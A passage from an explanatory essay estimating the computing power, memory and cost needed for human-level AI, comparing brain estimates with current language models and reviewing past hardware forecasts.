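He gets this figure by comparing people with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Byrnes guesses that compression could reduce this to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that GPT-3 would still hold a hundred times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up one gigabyte. He thinks at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge,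 so he multiplies by ten to get 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, he calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount, and he suspects the true rate is lower.

The result depends heavily on the guess that GPT-3 stores a hundred times as much knowledge as a person. If it stored only as much as a person, the same calculation would give 1,000 gigabytes. One reader objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already stored everything needed for human-level language.

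If Byrnes is right, the brain uses over a thousand synapses to store each bit, even though experiments have found that a single synapse can hold at least 4.7 bits. He suggests several possible reasons. Each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately, while a program can store one edge detector and apply it to the whole picture. This explanation covers only the visual cortex, which is 18% of the neocortex. More generally, a synapse both stores information and computes with it, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. Spare synapses would also protect the brain against noise and the death of neurons.

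Memory bandwidth would not be much of a problem if there were only 10 gigabytes to read. The RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes a second, enough to read the entire store 100 times. Byrnes doubts that people consult more than a small part of their memories at any moment. Someone looking at a painting may fail to connect it with a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing, which would be odd if the brain checked every memory against the painting.

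In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised about 9,000 books. Byrnes estimated that the text would take about 3 gigabytes if compressed as ordinary English, and possibly much more, since Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress. He kept his 75% because he had already left some room for error. But 100 gigabytes is four times what the card holds, and even if it all fitted, the card could read that much only ten times a second. The PC would have to keep most of its knowledge in slower memory and fetch what it needed, so Byrnes's estimate now depends much more on his claim that most memories are dormant.

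Byrnes also admitted that he had confused the amount of useful information a system has stored with the capacity it needs in order to learn. A learning brain may keep track of a vast number of ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. This could explain why AI researchers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. Byrnes guesses that updating these unlikely ideas accounts for less than 1% of synaptic events, but he accepts that it could make memory bandwidth a serious constraint after all.

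### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, whose estimates of the brain's energy efficiency appeared in an earlier debate, agreed that 10^14 synaptic events a second was a good middle estimate. He denied that an RTX 4090 could process them. The card reaches 10^14 FLOP/s or more only when it multiplies dense matrices, large tables in which most of the numbers are not zero. Connections in the cortex are sparse. According to Cannell, at most a tenth of the possible connections within a local area exist, so a dense table for 10^14 synapses would need 10^15 entries, most of them zeros. Going through the table 100 times a second would take:

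10^15 entries × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

He added that the cerebellum would be even more expensive because its wiring is sparser.

The card's memory is also too slow, as it is for brain simulations. At one byte per operation, 10^14 operations a second require 10^14 bytes a second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can fetch. Cannell concluded that running the network would take 100 of these cards. Storing the network's 10^14 bytes would take over 4,000.

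A computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models reached a similar conclusion in the same discussion. He multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses and 1,000 updates a second, and got 6.8×10^16 operations a second. Seventeen Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many at their peak low-precision speed. But storing one byte per synapse would take 68 terabytes, so he estimated that the system would need 960 data-centre chips, costing about $24 million.

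Byrnes replied that a program doesn't need a counterpart for every synapse. The cortex has narrow columns of about 100 neurons, and he guesses that a programmer could treat each column as a single unit. A group of synapses might likewise count as one connection, if ten neighbouring synapses act together on a dendrite and ten neighbouring columns repeat the pattern. The brain may represent an idea by activating a particular set of scattered neurons, but a program could give the idea a serial number and look it up.

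Cannell's answer was that the amount of information in a network doesn't determine how large an efficient version of it has to be. Compressed information usually takes more computation to use. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in much less memory than a lookup table, but it has to run through all its parameters to work out what is at a single point, which the table can find almost at once. Cannell thought the language areas of the brain do roughly what a language model does, with a larger and sparser network that needs less computation for its size. Compressing the brain's 10^14 synapses into 10 gigabytes would therefore increase the FLOP/s needed, and he thought Byrnes had ignored this.

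Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3 to test whether the brain uses extra synapses to save computation. If it does, it should do much more thinking per FLOP than a compact model. He treated one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, about 3×10^11 FLOP, as comparable to a thought that takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, the tenth of it that does similar work would use 3×10^12 FLOP in that time. By this estimate, the brain uses ten times as much computation as GPT-3 for a comparable thought.

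Cannell repeated the calculation with 8×10^11 FLOP for GPT-3 and 3×10^11 to 3×10^12 for the brain, and found no clear difference. He also noted that people learn language from perhaps a hundredth as much text as GPT-3 does, and thought the brain's larger network was there to make this possible. Neither calculation can show which is more efficient, because nobody has shown that a pass through GPT-3 accomplishes as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought. If it accomplishes much less, the brain could still be doing more with each FLOP.

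Byrnes and Cannell agree on the number of synaptic events but disagree about whether a program has to process them. If it does, Cannell's objections are very strong, and one gaming card is at least a hundred times too slow. Byrnes's case for a single card requires programmers to find an algorithm that suits the chip, and they can infer little about what that algorithm would need from the sparseness of the brain's wiring.

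### Savings that programmers might miss

Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain, and may have produced efficiencies that programmers won't find. On this view, millions of lifetimes of trial and error have shaped the structure of a newborn's brain and its rules for learning. Christiano also suggests that the brain performs some tasks about as efficiently as possible, which would leave programmers little room to do those tasks with less computing power.

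Other people expect programs to be far more efficient than brains, because evolution hardly selected for the ability to write software or invent technology. Byrnes is skeptical of both positions. He accepts that the brain has some finely adjusted structure, but thinks a small team could reproduce what matters by trial and error. When people propose better designs for intelligence, he usually finds that the brain already uses them or uses something he prefers. He expects most of the savings in computing power to come from the move to silicon.

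However, he takes the possibility of a missed principle seriously, listing it first among the ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The brain might use some principle that isn't strictly necessary for intelligence but vastly reduces the computing power it requires. Researchers could build an AGI without that principle by using more computing power, and still not have discovered it several years later.

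The list also includes problems that Byrnes, and perhaps everyone else, has not thought of. His memory argument may also be badly confused, he says, in which case an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes. Or researchers might settle on an algorithm of which only a small part is useful. They first used attention, a method that lets a language model relate each word to the others, with other components that later proved unnecessary. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely to matter for long, since somebody would probably find the useful part within three years. He lowered his probabilities slightly in response to Cannell's criticisms of a draft.

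### Chess players, insects and crows

In 2018 Paul Christiano used chess to argue that a mind designed for a particular kind of work might need surprisingly little computing power. He said that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than a person, even though people once thought the game demanded the full use of human intelligence. He thought science made better use of the human brain than chess does, though it wasn't clear how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outdo people at both.

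Byrnes found no explanation of the insect comparison from Christiano, so he tried to reconstruct the reasoning. A chess program like AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, probably has fewer than 50 million parameters. A honey bee has about a billion synapses, so the program's network is probably at least 20 times smaller.

That comparison is of memory, and the program looks less efficient in the amount of computation it needs. Its network applies most of its parameters to each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position with 50 million parameters could take 6×10^9 FLOP, and the program examines many positions before each move. A bee's billion synapses, at one spike a second and one FLOP per spike, need only 10^9 FLOP/s. Christiano may have had a more efficient program in mind, but this one doesn't show that superhuman chess takes less computing than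 an insect's brain performs.

Chess also has fixed rules and a fully visible board, which make it unusually easy to program efficiently. The comparison is better evidence that people are poor judges of which tasks need a lot of computing than it is evidence of how much computing scientific research needs.

### Could old computers have been enough?

Some AI researchers have claimed that much less computing power would be enough. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough for intelligence "if only we knew how to program them". Those machines ran about a million instructions a second, a hundred-millionth of the speed Moravec estimated for the brain.

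McCarthy thought that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match people at a task, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess players divide a position into parts and consider how the parts interact, while chess programs examine the board as a whole. He said the programs make up for this with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in Deep Blue's case. He expected better understanding to produce human-level chess programs that needed far less computation. He gave a similar explanation for Go, which computers still played badly in 2007. DeepMind's programs later beat the best human players, but they did it with large neural networks and millions of practice games rather than a clearer account of how people divide up the board.

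His principle may often be right, but it can't be used to estimate how much understanding would reduce the computation needed. Some tasks also require a minimum amount of computation, however well we understand them. For example, a program that responds to a whole picture has to process every part of it. Moravec estimated that detecting edges and movement as the retina does takes 10^9 instructions a second, a thousand times what the machines of the 1970s could do.

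Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought a superintelligence could probably write a program for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, that would match a person's intelligence and run at human speed. He also thought people might eventually get an AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, but he supposed that coming fairly close to this could take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim.

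One objection to the claim about the 286 is that the chip is too slow to process live video, which takes at least a few operations for every point of every image. At ten images a second, a picture of 640 by 480 points has about 3 million points a second to process, and the chip ran at only about ten million cycles a second. Byrnes adds that a 286 can address no more than 16 megabytes of memory. He suspects this is too little to hold the knowledge a mind needs to deal with a complicated world, and that the chip is too slow to make up for the missing knowledge by working things out each time.

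The video objection would not apply to a mind that communicated only in text, and Yudkowsky allowed that his program might have poorer control of fine movements. The memory objection is harder to avoid. A 1995 home computer was faster than a 286, but Moravec puts even the expensive workstations of the mid-1990s at 100 million instructions a second, a tenth of his figure for the retina alone. The lack of a proof that such a machine could not run a human-level mind is weak support for the claim that it could, because proofs that no program can do a task within a given limit are rare even for simple tasks.

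Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, took nearly the opposite view in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that it was probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence before hardware is as powerful as a brain. He mentioned one far-fetched exception, a mind on weaker hardware that thinks very slowly. On McCarthy's computers, at a million operations a second, a program that needs 10^14 operations for one second of thought would take about three years to complete them.

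### What forecasters expect

In March 2019, Anthony Aguirre asked forecasters on Metaculus how much computing power a human-level mind would need. His question, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019), assumes that by 2075 somebody will have produced a full brain emulation, a program that passes a strong Turing test, or a computer system that otherwise matches human intelligence. (In a Turing test, a program tries to convince a judge that it is human.) The system has to run at about human speed.

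When Byrnes wrote in 2023, 108 people had answered Aguirre's question on Metaculus. Their median was 3×10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his ceiling of 10^14. By autumn 2025, there were 126 forecasters and the median was 1.6×10^17. Together they gave a 50% probability to the range from 3.5×10^14 to 5.4×10^19, and 25% to anything lower. They therefore gave less than a 25% chance that 10^14 is enough, while Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a slightly slower card is enough.

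Part of the disagreement may arise because the Metaculus question covers any program that reaches human level, including a brain emulation or one that relies on brute force, whereas Byrnes asked about efficient programs. He wondered whether forecasters were assuming that algorithms would improve little before AGI, so that only larger models could reach it. He also thought that a much larger version of the language models of 2023 might pass the Metaculus test without being able to do science like von Neumann. If so, passing the test that way could take far more computing power than an efficient program would need to meet the harder standard of doing science at his level.

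We can't tell from the median which estimate is right. Aguirre meant the question mainly to collect estimates. It is not due to be settled until 2075, so forecasters have had no results to learn from, and many of them have probably read the same few published calculations.

### The first AGI and the leanest one

These claims also refer to different times, and a program that is possible in principle may be decades or centuries away. The table lists the claims, with rough speeds for the old computers.

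| Claim | Operations a second | What the program would be |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median, autumn 2025 | 1.6×10^17 | A brain emulation or an AI that meets the question's tests |
| Byrnes | At most 10^14 | An AGI about three years after the methods become widely known |
| Yudkowsky on a 1995 home computer | At most 10^8 | Near the best that people could write after 100 to 1,000 years |
| McCarthy | 10^6 | A program by people who understood intelligence well enough |
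| Yudkowsky on a 286 | About 10^6 | A program by a superintelligence |

None of these figures is an estimate for the first AGI, unless an emulation or a brute-force program comes first. Its builders will want to get it working, and may use as much hardware as they can afford before they spend time making it efficient. An AGI could need 10^18 FLOP/s when it first appears and 10^14 a few years later. This kind of delay would occur if programmers had to build a whole artificial brain before they could design Bostrom's modules.

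Byrnes doubts that the first AGI has to run on one of the world's largest computers. Researchers try many more ideas on small machines than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group could be the first to find a much more efficient algorithm. That group would probably try to reach human level on its own machines before anyone paid to run the algorithm on a larger scale.

A program that needs little computing power to run could still take a lot to produce. Byrnes points out that if a brain's computing rate stays roughly constant, raising a child into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky had suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI systems, apparently by extrapolating from language models. One explanation for the gap is that a network as large as the brain would benefit from millions of years of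 learning, but people don't live that long. Byrnes thinks this accounts for only a small part of the gap and says he has no good explanation for the rest.

At the human ratio, training the AGI would take 20 years of computing at 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 6×10^22 FLOP. A thousand gaming cards could do that in about nine days if they shared the work perfectly. At Karnofsky's ratio, the same thousand cards would need several hundred thousand years.

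## What present AI systems use to run

Byrnes and Cannell both used GPT-3, from 2020, when they compared language models with the brain. Developers have since published the sizes of far more capable models, so anyone can now estimate how many FLOP/s it takes to run a program that writes software or answers graduate-level science questions.

### Operations per token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words. To write, the model calculates which token should come next, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. Nearly all of this work is multiplying numbers by the model's parameters and adding up the products, so each parameter used requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.

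GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, which comes to 3.5×10^11 FLOP per token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many separate sub-networks (the experts) and a small selector that picks a few of them for each token. These models use only the parameters in the selected experts, plus those that every token passes through.

Mistral (2026), a French company, gives its Mistral Large 4 a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts, and each step uses four of them and one more that every token shares. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people speak or read, the model needs:

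2 × 5.2×10^10 parameters = 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 × 10 tokens a second = 10^12 FLOP/s

That is a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and a tenth of the bottom of his range. It is also a hundredth of 10^14, which is both Moravec's estimate and Byrnes's ceiling.

Most of the gap comes from the brain having 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, while the model has only 10^12 parameters. The connections are used at similar rates. At ten tokens a second, the model uses each parameter about once every two seconds on average, and a synapse receives a spike about once every one to ten seconds. These rates are similar only because the comparison assumes ten tokens a second.

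### Long texts

The rule of two operations leaves out attention, which links each new token to the earlier ones. In a plain design, every layer of the network does about four operations per earlier token for each number it uses to represent a token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and uses 8,000 numbers in each, which is typical of large models:

4 × 60 × 8,000 = 1.9×10^6 FLOP for each earlier token

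Attention adds 2% to the 10^11 FLOP per token when there are 1,000 earlier tokens, and takes as much computation as everything else when there are about 54,000. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. At that length, it would need about 2×10^12 FLOP for each new token if every layer processed the full text, or 2×10^13 FLOP/s at ten tokens a second. Developers avoid much of this computation by having some layers process only part of the text or a compressed version of it, so the true figure may be much lower.

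The plain design would also need about 10^18 FLOP to read a document of a million tokens, or 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would take 50 hours to finish it. Spread over those 50 hours, the model's computation would average 6×10^12 FLOP/s.

### Hidden reasoning and many agents

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Companies often hide this reasoning from the user, but it takes as much computation per token as the answer does. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for an answer of 500 tokens, it uses 41 times as much computation as the answer alone would take.

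Much of the recent progress has come from reasoning models. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. Developers also train reasoning models differently, so the extra tokens they generate may not explain the whole difference.

A company can also run many agents on one task. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Several agents may divide up a job, or all attempt the same problem so that the company can use the best answer. The table gives the computing needed in five cases for a model with 52 billion active parameters and plain attention.

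| Use | Tokens a second in total | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation, short text | 10 | 10^12 |
| One conversation, a million tokens of text | 10 | 2×10^13 |
| Ten visible tokens a second, with 40 hidden tokens for each | 410 | 4×10^13 |
| 100 agents, each with 100,000 tokens of text | 5,000 | 1.5×10^15 |
| 1,000 agents, each with a million tokens of text | 100,000 | 2×10^17 |

So the same model can need a tenth of Carlsmith's lowest figure or twice his highest, depending on how people use it.

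These rates measure computation per second of running time, but a large group of agents may finish in minutes what takes a person all day. A fairer comparison divides the total computation by the time a person would need for the same job. If the 100 agents spend ten minutes on a task that takes a person eight hours, they use about 9×10^17 FLOP, or 3×10^13 FLOP for each second the person would have worked. That figure would reach Carlsmith's central estimate only if the agents took most of the eight hours.

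Leaving attention aside, the model could process 36 million tokens per hour of a person's work before exceeding 10^15 FLOP/s on this measure. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, that would cost about $76 an hour. Agents reread a lot of old text, which is cheaper. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens, or $0.07 if the model has processed the text before and kept the results.

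Some systems have gone far past that level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of small visual puzzles. OpenAI then charged $60 per million output tokens for its o1 reasoning model. At that price, $3,000 would pay for 50 million tokens. If o3 had as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4, it used about 5×10^18 FLOP on each puzzle. For a puzzle that takes a person five minutes, this comes to nearly 2×10^16 FLOP/s, or 17 times Carlsmith's central estimate. The size of o3 is a guess, but the example shows how much computing brute force can use on a task that is easy for people.

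### Holding the model in memory

All of a model's parameters have to be in memory, including those of experts that a particular token doesn't use. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.05 terabytes, which requires four AMD MI355X chips. News.at reports that the examples in the model's documentation run on eight graphics chips. An RTX 4090 gaming card does arithmetic 80 times as fast as the model needs to generate ten tokens a second, but holding the model in memory would take 44 of these cards.

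The storage that Mistral's models need has grown much faster than the arithmetic they do per token. systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* lists Mixtral 8x22B at 141 billion parameters, with 39 billion active, and Mistral Large 3 at 675 billion, with 41 billion active. From Mixtral to Mistral Large 4, the total parameter count grew more than sevenfold, while the computation per token grew by only a third.

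Bandwidth is also a tighter limit than arithmetic when a machine serves one user. For each token, the chips must fetch 52 gigabytes of active parameters. At ten tokens a second, that is 5×10^11 bytes a second, half of what an RTX 4090 can fetch, while the arithmetic uses about 1% of the card's arithmetic capacity. Providers therefore run many conversations together and use each parameter they fetch for several of them. A model can process the tokens of its input together in the same way, but it has to write its output one token at a time. This is probably partly why Mistral charges three times as much for output as for input.

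The model also has to store its intermediate results for the text it has processed. Without compression, these take nearly a megabyte per token. A hundred agents with 100,000 tokens each would need almost 10 terabytes, nine times as much as the model itself. Designs that compress these results need less memory, but large groups of agents can still occupy far more chips than their FLOP/s alone would require.

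### Models of unknown size

Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the most capable closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Epoch AI's table of leading models gives parameter counts for the open models, which anyone can download, but for only one closed model, GPT-4. It lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. If all of those parameters were active, GPT-4 would need 4×10^13 FLOP/s to produce ten tokens a second.

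Open models are a reasonable guide to what closed ones could do a little earlier. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. The gap is larger in some fields, and an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills. Mistral Large 4 is probably further behind than the best open models, since Mistral's own documentation ranks it below the Chinese ones. If a leading closed model had ten times as many active parameters, the first figure in the table would rise to 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

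### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The computing needed to reach a given test score changes quickly. Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest prices that providers charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model used to complete a test. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The factor was 4.7 on a test of repairing software, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points, and the price might not have fallen at all.

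Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any provider can offer, so competition keeps their price close to the cost of the hardware. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year in both science and mathematics. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, counting better training data as part of these. They assumed that hardware gets 30% cheaper each year. According to their source, it gives 30% more performance per dollar each year, which is a slightly slower improvement and would make the factor about 3.5.

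That rate applies to the best models for the money. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model in their data, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone would explain. The rate also depends on the score, with the price falling 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) takes the figure of 3.22 for science questions from *The Price of Progress* and gives it half the weight in an overall estimate of efficiency gains.

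The price per token has fallen faster in some comparisons, but it doesn't reflect the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. The cost of running the leading model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the leading models became larger and reasoned for longer. On the science test, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as progress overall.

If the computing needed for an AGI fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, it would fall by a factor of 33 over the three years that Byrnes allowed. A system that first ran at 10^17 FLOP/s would take about six years to reach his ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s. Nobody knows whether a trend from 19 months of test prices would apply to such a system.

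Gaming cards show the same fall in cost. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, LG's 32-billion-parameter model EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% and came within two points of o1 on two broader measures. EXAONE 4.0 needs about 6×10^10 FLOP per token. The data end in August 2025. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the delay may be longer in ordinary use.

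### Savings in training

Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient don't measure the computation needed to run a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and compared their scores with the computation used to train them. They estimated how much the score rises with extra training compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, with each family trained by one method at several sizes. They attributed any further rise to better algorithms and data.

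The central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But estimates vary widely between the Llama families, and the full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

A sixfold saving in training compute brings a smaller saving in running the model. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. If that holds, a model trained with a sixth of the compute would be about 2.4 times smaller, which is close to their own factor of 3 for the saving in running a model. The connection between training compute and running compute is weaker for reasoning models, because developers can now raise a model's score by letting it write more tokens without making it larger.

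### What the models can do

The leading models now do as well as specialists or better on tests with clear answers. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 85% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI's table. People with doctorates in the relevant subjects scored about 70% when OpenAI tested them in 2024.

Longer tasks are a harder test. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict these horizons fairly well. By their formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to about three hours. At the rate the best scores were rising, the horizon would grow more than sevenfold in a year, reaching about 23 hours, or roughly three working days, for the best models of August 2026. The progress that Epoch AI has recorded since then is consistent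 with this extrapolation.

A model with a horizon of 23 hours still fails half the tasks of that length, and most employers would expect better from a skilled person. It also doesn't learn a job as people do, because its parameters stay fixed while it works. Anything it picks up has to stay in the text it is processing or in notes it can reread. A new employee who makes a mistake once will often avoid it for years without consulting notes.

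### Do the missing abilities need more computing?

If present models are already most of the way to human-level work, the estimates based on the brain are much higher than that work requires. Generating ten tokens a second takes 10^12 FLOP/s, and even long reasoning on a hard problem usually takes less than 10^15 FLOP/s when averaged over the time a person would need. The comparison is a little unfair because the brain also has to see, move and keep the body alive. But even if only a tenth of the brain does the sort of work that language models do, that tenth's share of Carlsmith's central estimate is 10^14 FLOP/s, a hundred times what one copy of Mistral Large 4 needs.

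None of this contradicts Carlsmith, who did not claim that 10^15 was a minimum. But the models are evidence against treating it as one, at least for answering exam questions and writing ordinary software.

The opposite reading is that computers have again taken over the work that suits them, as they did with arithmetic and chess, and that the remaining work needs more computing. The rising cost of the leading models partly supports this. If each further step towards human reliability took ten times as much computing, three steps would bring a model from 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

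Making a model reliable might not take that much extra computation. If a model succeeds half the time and a perfect checker is available, seven independent attempts reduce the failure rate to under 1%, for seven times the computation. In practice, the attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it every time. Many tasks also have no good checker. Where both problems apply, more attempts would hardly help.

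The computing power needed for learning on the job is harder to estimate. A training step takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so a version of Mistral Large 4 that trained on everything it read, at ten tokens a second, would need only 3×10^12 FLOP/s. But language models learn from far more text than any person ever reads. If a model had to practise on a thousand invented examples for each real one it encountered on the job, the figure would rise to 3×10^15 FLOP/s.

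At present one copy of the parameters can serve many users at once, which is a large part of why the models are cheap. If every copy learned a different job and changed most of its parameters, each would also need its own terabyte of memory, and its parameters would have to be fetched separately. Storing what each copy had learned in a small set of extra parameters would avoid most of this, if a set that small could hold what a person learns in years at a job.

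The argument that the missing abilities would need a lot of computing power therefore depends on how efficiently a machine can learn from experience, and the computing power present systems use to run is very weak evidence about that. It is good evidence that a large amount of skilled work needs less computing power than most estimates for the brain, but much weaker evidence about a system that could take over a whole job and get better at it.

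## What the estimates have been used to predict

Forecasters turn an estimate of the operations needed into a date by working out how much computing a dollar buys, how fast that amount is growing, and what somebody would pay for a machine that can do a person's work. From these they calculate when enough hardware will become affordable, and they assume that the software will be ready by then or soon after.

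Grace (2015) estimated for AI Impacts when running a human-level mind would cost no more than paying a person $100 an hour. At the time, an hour's use of hardware cost about 10^-13 dollars for each FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second converts very roughly to 3×10^13 FLOP/s, which would cost $3 an hour. A mind that needed 10^18 FLOP/s would cost $100,000 an hour. Prices were falling tenfold about every four years. At that rate, the cost of 10^18 FLOP/s would fall to $100 an hour in 2027. For 10^22 FLOP/s this would take until 2043, and for 10^25 until 2055.

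By 2022 computing prices had fallen slightly faster than Grace's trend. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card went on sale that year for about $1,600. If the cards last three years, enough of them for 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $730 an hour, not counting electricity or the rest of the computers. The trend gives about $1,800 an hour for 2022.

The predicted date also depends on how far the price of the hardware is assumed to have to fall. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so he based his prediction on when the price would reach $1,000. Grace expected somebody to build an AI once the hardware cost $1 million, because a computer that did $50-an-hour work around the clock for three years would earn about that much. Using $1,000 instead of $1 million makes the predicted date 12 years later.

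### How the hardware dates turned out

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap computers would match the brain in the 2020s. The RTX 4090 performs 8×10^13 FLOP/s, so he was nearly right about speed. But he thought the machine would also need 100 terabytes of memory, about 4,000 times what the card has. By 2009 he was more cautious, expecting home computers, which then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, to take another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. The card arrived well before that, probably because most of the gain came from graphics chips, which the MIPS rating of a home computer's main processor leaves out.

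Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5×10^12 operations a second. Speed would have to double about six times to reach 10^14 and about sixteen times to reach 10^17, his upper bound for the brain. He assumed that it would double every 12 to 18 months. The table shows that his date ranges for both speeds were right.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives two dates for each level of detail and budget, because supercomputers and ordinary computers were improving at different rates. A project with $1 million could buy the hardware for a spiking network at 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019 on the supercomputer trend or in 2042 on the ordinary-computer trend. A project with $1 billion could buy it in 2008 or 2023.

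The predicted date of 2008 was already impossible when it was published. That year's fastest machine, Roadrunner, reached 1.7×10^15 FLOP/s and cost roughly $100 million, so $1 billion would have bought about a sixtieth of the required 10^18 FLOP/s. The supercomputer column seems to assume that 10^15 FLOP/s cost only $1 million. The slower trend gave a much more accurate date. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, a year earlier than that trend predicted.

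| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | 8×10^13 for about $1,600 in 2022 |
| Bostrom, 1998: fastest machine at 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | 2.6×10^14 by October 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: fastest machine at 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: 10^18 for $1 billion | 2008 or 2023 | 2022 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: 10^18 for $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | $1 million bought about 5×10^16 in gaming cards in 2022 |

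### The software did not follow

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, and more than twenty years later nobody has built a machine that can do everything a person can. Grace had pointed out that if human-level hardware arrived and human-level AI didn't follow, hardware couldn't be the only thing that matters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the fastest machines were used for physics, and AI researchers had to wait years for the same speed at a price they could afford. Moravec and Bostrom had both expected this delay.

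Bostrom's separate prediction about software was that neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012 for engineers to build on them, though he called this a wild guess. He also thought that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with a trillion parameters. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2033 at less than 50%.

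Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, forecast when emulation would arrive by considering scanning and modeling as well as computing power. His program generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing random values for each uncertain quantity. For each future, it picked a level of detail, usually close to a full electrical model, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then fitted a curve to past computer prices to find when that budget would pay for a fast enough computer. Serious work on scanning would begin within the next 30 years and take about a decade. Sandberg could only guess how long it would take to learn to turn scans into working models. In each future, emulation arrived once the computer, the scanning technology and the modeling knowledge were all ready.

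The model gives emulation a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 and a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, assuming it arrives at all. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the simulated futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of past prices, the median moved only to 2059, but the share of futures in which computers never became fast enough rose from 20% to 51%. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Its most useful result is that the amount of warning people get depends on which requirement is met last. If it is hardware, they will see emulated mice and monkeys first, but a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure.

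### Biological anchors

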